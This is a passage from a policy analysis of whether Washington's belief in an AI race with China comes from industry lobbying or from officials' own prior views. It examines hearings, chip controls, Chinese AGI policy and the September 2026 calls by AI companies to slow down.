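Industry views can also reach the government without a briefing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used to be a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Officials like these may have believed in the race before they took office. Counting only briefings would therefore miss some of the industry's influence, and attributing beliefs that officials already held to briefings would overstate the effect of the briefings.

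*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. It cites the political scientist Jack Snyder, whose 1991 book *Myths of Empire* examined how such groups sold expansion and military spending as necessary for national security. Snyder also described "blowback", in which leaders come to believe their side's propaganda, or find that the public believes it too firmly for them to change course. If that has happened with AI, officials could keep believing in the race after the companies stop promoting it.

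### Race talk as an argument against rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He blames officials as much as companies. He argues that companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story, so each has a reason to encourage the other.

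Abiri argues that sacrificing rules makes sense only if three things are true:

1. The lead that a country gains by deregulating will last.
2. Regulation slows companies down substantially.
3. The extra speed improves security by more than the lost rules would have.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he points to how quickly Chinese models closed most of the gap with American ones. Against the second, he argues that clear rules can encourage investment and innovation. Against the third, he thinks deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, would spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and could eventually lead companies to release systems that nobody can control. If every country drops its rules for fear that others will, they all face these dangers without any of them gaining a lasting lead.

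Abiri's list of conditions is useful because officials who accept that China is close could still reject any of the three. His evidence against them is uneven. People who expect a permanent lead think it will begin when AI can do AI research, so past gaps can't disprove their view. Much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns environmental law, as he acknowledges, and may not apply to AI. His argument also doesn't fit every company. Anthropic cited competition with China when it asked for tighter chip controls, and in 2026 it wanted binding rules for every developer.

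The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, writes that race talk grew from an occasional talking point into an established position shared by government, the military and industry. It sees the effects in competition law, data privacy and public support for AI development. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes policymakers and most think tanks as caught up in a winner-takes-all view. Both are critics' judgments, and neither measures how many officials hold the view or how firmly.

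The evidence is mixed on whether officials have stopped listening to people who question the race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws is an exception. In the spring of 2026, conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. People who question the race can therefore expect attacks. But Sanders held his event on Capitol Hill, and soon afterwards *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration was considering official AI talks with China, which Bessent would lead.

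### What interviews and hearings show

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. The experts worried mostly about capture that would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The most common channels of influence they named were:

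| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Briefings on China could work through at least three of these channels: agenda, advocacy and information. But the study recorded what experts thought was happening and didn't test whether any official had changed their mind. It also included only 17 experts, too few to show how common each channel is. It is mainly useful here because it suggests that companies may have more influence over which questions officials ask than over the answers they reach.

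*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives one reason why the briefings might strengthen race thinking inside the government. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, and in AI those people often work for the companies that the rules would cover. The article also warns that rushing to regulate can lead to capture, so a company that asks for rules may still be acting in its own interests.

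In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) looked for signs of influence in what senators said at six hearings on AI oversight. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the hearings in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

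Her best evidence is a dropped caveat. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do these things. In July the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". This is the second sign of amplification, though the claim is about AI's benefits rather than China.

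The evidence on China is weaker. Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had laid it out, but her example, Senator Chris Coons, spoke before both of her industry witnesses who stressed foreign competition. Coons worried at the first hearing, in May 2023, that China wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values. William Dally of Nvidia talked about preserving the American lead that September, and Rijul Gupta of the start-up DeepMedia warned against copying Chinese regulation in April 2024. Leach's evidence that senators learned to see AI as unstoppable has the same problem. Senator Cory Booker said nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, four months before Dally used the same image.

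Senators may have heard these ideas from companies before the hearings. Altman, for example, had dinner with about 60 members of the House the night before his May 2023 testimony, and nobody published a transcript. But the public record supports at least as well the idea that senators already had their own worries about China. At that first hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, not Altman, raised the subject of Chinese AI research.

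### What officials believed before ChatGPT

Washington was concerned about Chinese AI before the companies made their 2025 submissions. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

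This shows that the belief came before the briefings, but the industry may still have helped shape it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Their warnings probably carried more weight because they were official advisers rather than lobbyists.

The chip controls are better evidence that officials had their own reasons for wanting to stay ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and that America must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and first reported federal lobbying in 2023. The controls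 also went against the interests of Nvidia, the industry's most important supplier, which had the most to lose and wanted to keep selling to China.

*Wired* reported that several officials with connections to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, did the main work on those controls. By 2025 Chhabra was presenting Anthropic's case for chip controls to the Senate. He had brought his view of China from government to the company, which then argued for it in Washington.

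The two groups were never fully separate, though. The Georgetown center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now named Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. Researchers, officials and company staff who met at these organizations could have developed the same view of China together, in which case no one group persuaded the others.

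Biden's officials appear to have believed in the race privately as well. In January 2025, two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with the president's senior team came back to China, and that the team's decisions aimed to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch". The quoted words are the reporters' own summary, although Amadori and colleagues attribute them to Sullivan. Officials had less reason to appeal to voters in background conversations, so the account is fairly good evidence that they were sincere. It is much weaker evidence of where they got the belief, because by then they had been in close contact with AI companies for two years.

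In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had such a program. No public evidence connects his claim to the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised Palantir's chief executive, which makes it hard to separate official views from the industry's.

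Trump's officials accepted the companies' idea of a race with China but not their view of what it would take to win. Anthropic and OpenAI both told his administration that extremely powerful AI was only a few years away. But Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology instead of China's.

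That version was close to Nvidia's argument for selling chips abroad. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that many national security experts objected when the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Another explanation is that officials believed in a race for customers and thought chip sales would help them win it. Either way, officials did not simply accept what Anthropic told them. Nvidia may have had more influence, or its argument may have suited officials who already wanted to sell.

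### Whether China is pursuing general AI

Chinese leaders have openly said that they want to lead the world in AI, so American officials didn't need a company to tell them that China was a competitor. The dispute is over whether the Chinese state is trying to build AGI, and to do it first. Chinese statements on the subject point in different directions:

| Date | Who | What they said about general AI |
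|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership | Officials should attach importance to developing it and guard against its risks |
| February 2025 | Alibaba's chief executive | It is the company's primary objective |
| August 2025 | State Council, in its AI+ Initiative | Nothing; the plan is about using AI across the economy |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 | China will "explore development paths" for it |

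An American official reading the Politburo's statement in English could easily find it more alarming than a Chinese reader would. Transformer explains that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. According to the article, Beijing hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI on the American model would need. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek's publication of its best models fits their view, since a government trying to win a secret race would be unlikely to let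 its leading laboratory release them.

Comparisons of Chinese and American AI spending require more care. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu is fairly small, so the comparison understates Chinese spending. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is far less than the largest American technology companies spend, but it is not negligible. Amadori and colleagues overstate Chinese government spending when they describe 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics as a government investment. Their source is an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China about financing for the whole industry, not a program to build AGI.

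China could also be pursuing AGI by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will produce AGI and thinks a general AI must be able to act in the physical world. An analyst looking only for giant data centers could miss a program like his. His project also differs from OpenAI's, so the two institutions would probably disagree about which was ahead.

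The hardest question is why China has concentrated on using AI widely. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says this strategy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialized data and fewer advanced chips. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China might start racing if it had more chips, and supporters of chip controls could argue that their policy is working. If China would choose the same strategy even with unlimited chips, the controls aren't what keeps it from racing. Public documents can't settle this, because China wrote its recent plans while the controls were in place.

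On balance, the public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that the Chinese state supports AI in general but has not made AGI its main goal. This counts against the strongest version of the race narrative, though it doesn't rule out a secret program or a change of plan. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

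### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026 leading AI companies asked Washington for more caution, a rough test of who drives the race narrative. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and cooperate internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

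President Trump answered that controlling AI required only a smart president. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

If officials simply repeated what frontier developers told them, Trump should have become more cautious when Altman and Amodei did. He didn't, so by then the race narrative no longer depended on the two men's support. That could be because officials had their own reasons for believing it, or because, as in Snyder's blowback, Trump learned it from the industry and kept believing it after part of the industry changed its message. The episode fits both explanations equally well.

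It was also far from a controlled experiment:

- **The industry was divided.** In August Zuckerberg had called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Trump could have been listening to a different company.
- **Amodei still accepted part of the race narrative.** He tied the length of any slowdown to the lead over China, which gave Trump a reason to want a larger lead.
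- **Trump had other reasons to refuse.** AI investment was supporting the economy, and midterm elections were two months away.
- **Officials could suspect the companies' motives.** Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would help it. An official who believed that would discount a request for stricter rules.

Less than two weeks after rejecting the calls for a slowdown, Trump agreed to an AI dialogue with China. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The next day, Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

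The companies' September appeals probably didn't cause the dialogue, because the two governments had been considering one since the spring. But the dialogue does show that believing in a race doesn't prevent all cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. A channel for incidents could similarly make accidents less dangerous without slowing either country's AI development.

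### How Beijing reads American statements

Anyone in Beijing can read the companies' public submissions, including Anthropic's claim that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a coalition of democracies that would use its lead in AI to press authoritarian countries to change. A Chinese official who took these documents seriously would have good reason to want China to build powerful AI first, even if the party had never planned to compete for AGI.

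Chinese officials pay attention to American policy documents. China's 2017 AI plan closely followed some of the ideas in two reports the Obama administration published in October 2016. Samm Sacks told Transformer about a meeting she attended in Shanghai after the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that race talk in Washington could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most likely to support limits on AI.

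Beijing's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip is a more concrete case. Nvidia had sought to open the Chinese market by arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick boasted of getting those developers addicted, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then moved to discourage companies from buying the chip. Beijing also had security concerns and wanted to help Huawei. But if the report is right, Lutnick's version of Nvidia's argument helped close the market to the company.
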